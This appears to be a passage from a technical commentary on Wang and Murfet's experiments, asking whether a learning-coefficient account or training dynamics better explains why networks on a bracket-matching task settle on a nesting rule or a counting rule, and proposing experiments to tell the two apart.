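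The mixture of outcomes on the original data is also hard to explain as a sample from the posterior. With 200,000 examples, the equal-loss rule would produce a 70–30 split only if the two coefficients differed by about 0.07, or if the constants happened to cancel a larger difference. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors.

The new data could also have changed the path of training. The two rules have equal loss on the added sequences once fully learned, but partly learned versions may not. An almost nested sequence breaks the nesting rule only in its last two brackets, so a network gains little from checking the earlier ones and more from learning to count precisely. In many almost equal sequences, violations appear earlier and the counts are nearly balanced, which makes checking for violations more useful. This would account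 for both shifts without the learning coefficient, but nobody has tested it.

A direct check would be to measure the loss of half-trained networks on the added sequences. Another option is to take finished networks that use the nesting rule and continue training them on the almost nested data, with some added noise so that their weights can move. If they switched to counting, an early advantage in learning speed could not be the whole explanation. Wang and Murfet instead trained new networks from scratch, so the data can influence both the course of training and the rule they end up using.
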